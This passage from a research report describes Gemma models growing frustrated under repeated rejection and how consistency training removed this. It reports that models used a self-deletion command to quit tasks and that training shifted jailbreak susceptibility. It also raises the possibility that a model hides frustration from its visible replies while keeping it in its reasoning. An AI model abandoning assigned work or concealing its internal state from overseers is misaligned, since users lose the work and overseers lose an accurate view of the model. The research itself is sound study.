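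In a post on the same project, Shah describes several attempts to fix this without training, including rewriting all of Gemma's earlier replies in a calm tone after five or ten turns. When the rejections resumed, high frustration returned within five to seven more turns. This is consistent with Soligo's finding that hiding earlier replies reduces distress, because Soligo's team kept them hidden throughout, whereas here new frustrated replies could build up. Shah concludes that the model produces frustration afresh in response to its situation, rather than only carrying it over from earlier text. Sofroniew's team likewise found no persistent neural activity that stored an emotional state for Claude, though a model can look back at earlier text.

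Another attempt used encouraging rejections, such as telling the model it was getting closer. This cut self-deletion on puzzles by about three-quarters, but among conversations that reached turn 20, those with encouraging rejections showed more frustration than those with neutral ones. Shah compares this to a pressure cooker, in which positive framing hides the frustration until it breaks out more violently. A simpler explanation is that, with neutral rejections, many of the conversations with the most frustration probably ended in self-deletion before turn 20, so they were missing from the average.

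The successful method was consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a difficult version of a prompt as it would to a plain one. The researchers collected 1,868 points at which Gemma had written a highly frustrated reply. For each, they took a calm reply $y^*$ that the same model gave to the original task alone, sometimes after adjusting its tone, and trained the model to minimise

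$$-\log \pi(y^* \mid x, c)$$

where $x$ is the task and $c$ is the conversation of failed answers and rejections that followed. They compared this with training on ordinary instructions and with three methods that matched internal activations instead of replies.

| Training | High frustration at turn 20, user requests | High frustration at turn 20, puzzles | Self-deletion, user requests | Self-deletion, puzzles |
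|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 89.3% | 42% | 47% |
| Ordinary instructions | 78.4% | 46.7% | 18% | 9% |
| Matching calm replies | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2% | 0% |
| Matching layer activations | 89.6% | 86.7% | 45% | 39% |
| Matching attention | 84.8% | 90.7% | 37% | 43% |
| Matching MLP activations | 88.8% | 94.7% | 32% | 36% |

Matching calm replies is a form of SFT with no penalty on frustrated text, so Soligo's failure with SFT doesn't mean that calm examples are useless. The data here was larger and covered late points in conversations, after many rejections, where frustration was worst. The targets also differed, since Soligo's examples answered a user who had just objected, while these repeated what the model would say if nobody had objected. After 13 rejections, for instance, the trained model worked through a puzzle about the price of a bat and ball again and reached the correct answer.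 That suits a user who is wrong, but the rejections never contained useful information, so the tests can't show how the model would handle a valid objection.

The methods that matched activations didn't consistently lower frustration. Gautam and colleagues argue that these methods had no suitable target, because the plain prompt contains only the task, with nothing that corresponds to the 20 turns of rejection. The researchers didn't measure representations of emotion after the successful training, so that training may have made the replies calm without changing the rest of the model's reaction.

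The training had mixed effects elsewhere. It raised the model's alignment score from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when a prompt gave biographical facts about figures such as Hitler before a question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when the facts came after the question. The researchers think the model had learned to cooperate calmly, including with what looked like a request for role-play. The effect on harmful requests is uncertain because Shah and the paper's appendix report that refusals rose from 49% to 87%, while the main text describes the same change as a rise in successful attacks.

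Neither project trained its calmer model any further, so these results leave open whether the distress would come back after more fine-tuning.

### Newer Gemma models and inherited distress

Gemma 4 seems to have much less of the problem. Dhoot and Shah found that its frustration still rose with repeated rejection, but far less than Gemma 3's, and that it never used the command to delete itself. When they replaced the first six replies with frustrated ones, Gemma 3 continued in the same tone, while Gemma 4's frustration dropped sharply in the replies that followed.

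Dhoot and Shah then scored Gemma 4's written reasoning separately from its replies. Frustration in the replies rose over the conversation, while the reasoning stayed calm and analytical. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, frustration rose in both together. If Gemma 4 had learned only to keep frustration out of its replies, one might expect calm replies and frustrated reasoning. But the reasoning could also be calm because training discouraged emotional language there. The error bars were wide, and Dhoot and Shah don't know what Google changed.

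When a model learns from another model's answers, a process called distillation, it is difficult to prevent expressions of distress by removing distressed examples from the training data. Google DeepMind found that after such filtering, related behaviour could replace what was removed, and negative emotion persisted. But the model that wrote the answers didn't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers trained a Gemini base model on a different set of prompts, negative emotion fell by a similar amount whether the answers came from Gemini or from other companies' models.

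A smaller replication with open models found clearer signs of inheritance. Qwen3.5-9B-Base wrote more distressed text after training on Gemma 3's answers to 20,000 prompts than after training on Llama's. The difference remained after the experimenter removed every example in which a judge found even slight negative emotion. Removing about twice as many examples lowered average distress only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10. These scores are low, and the worst replies were milder than Gemma's own. Even so, Qwen picked up some of the tendency from answers in which the judge had found no distress.
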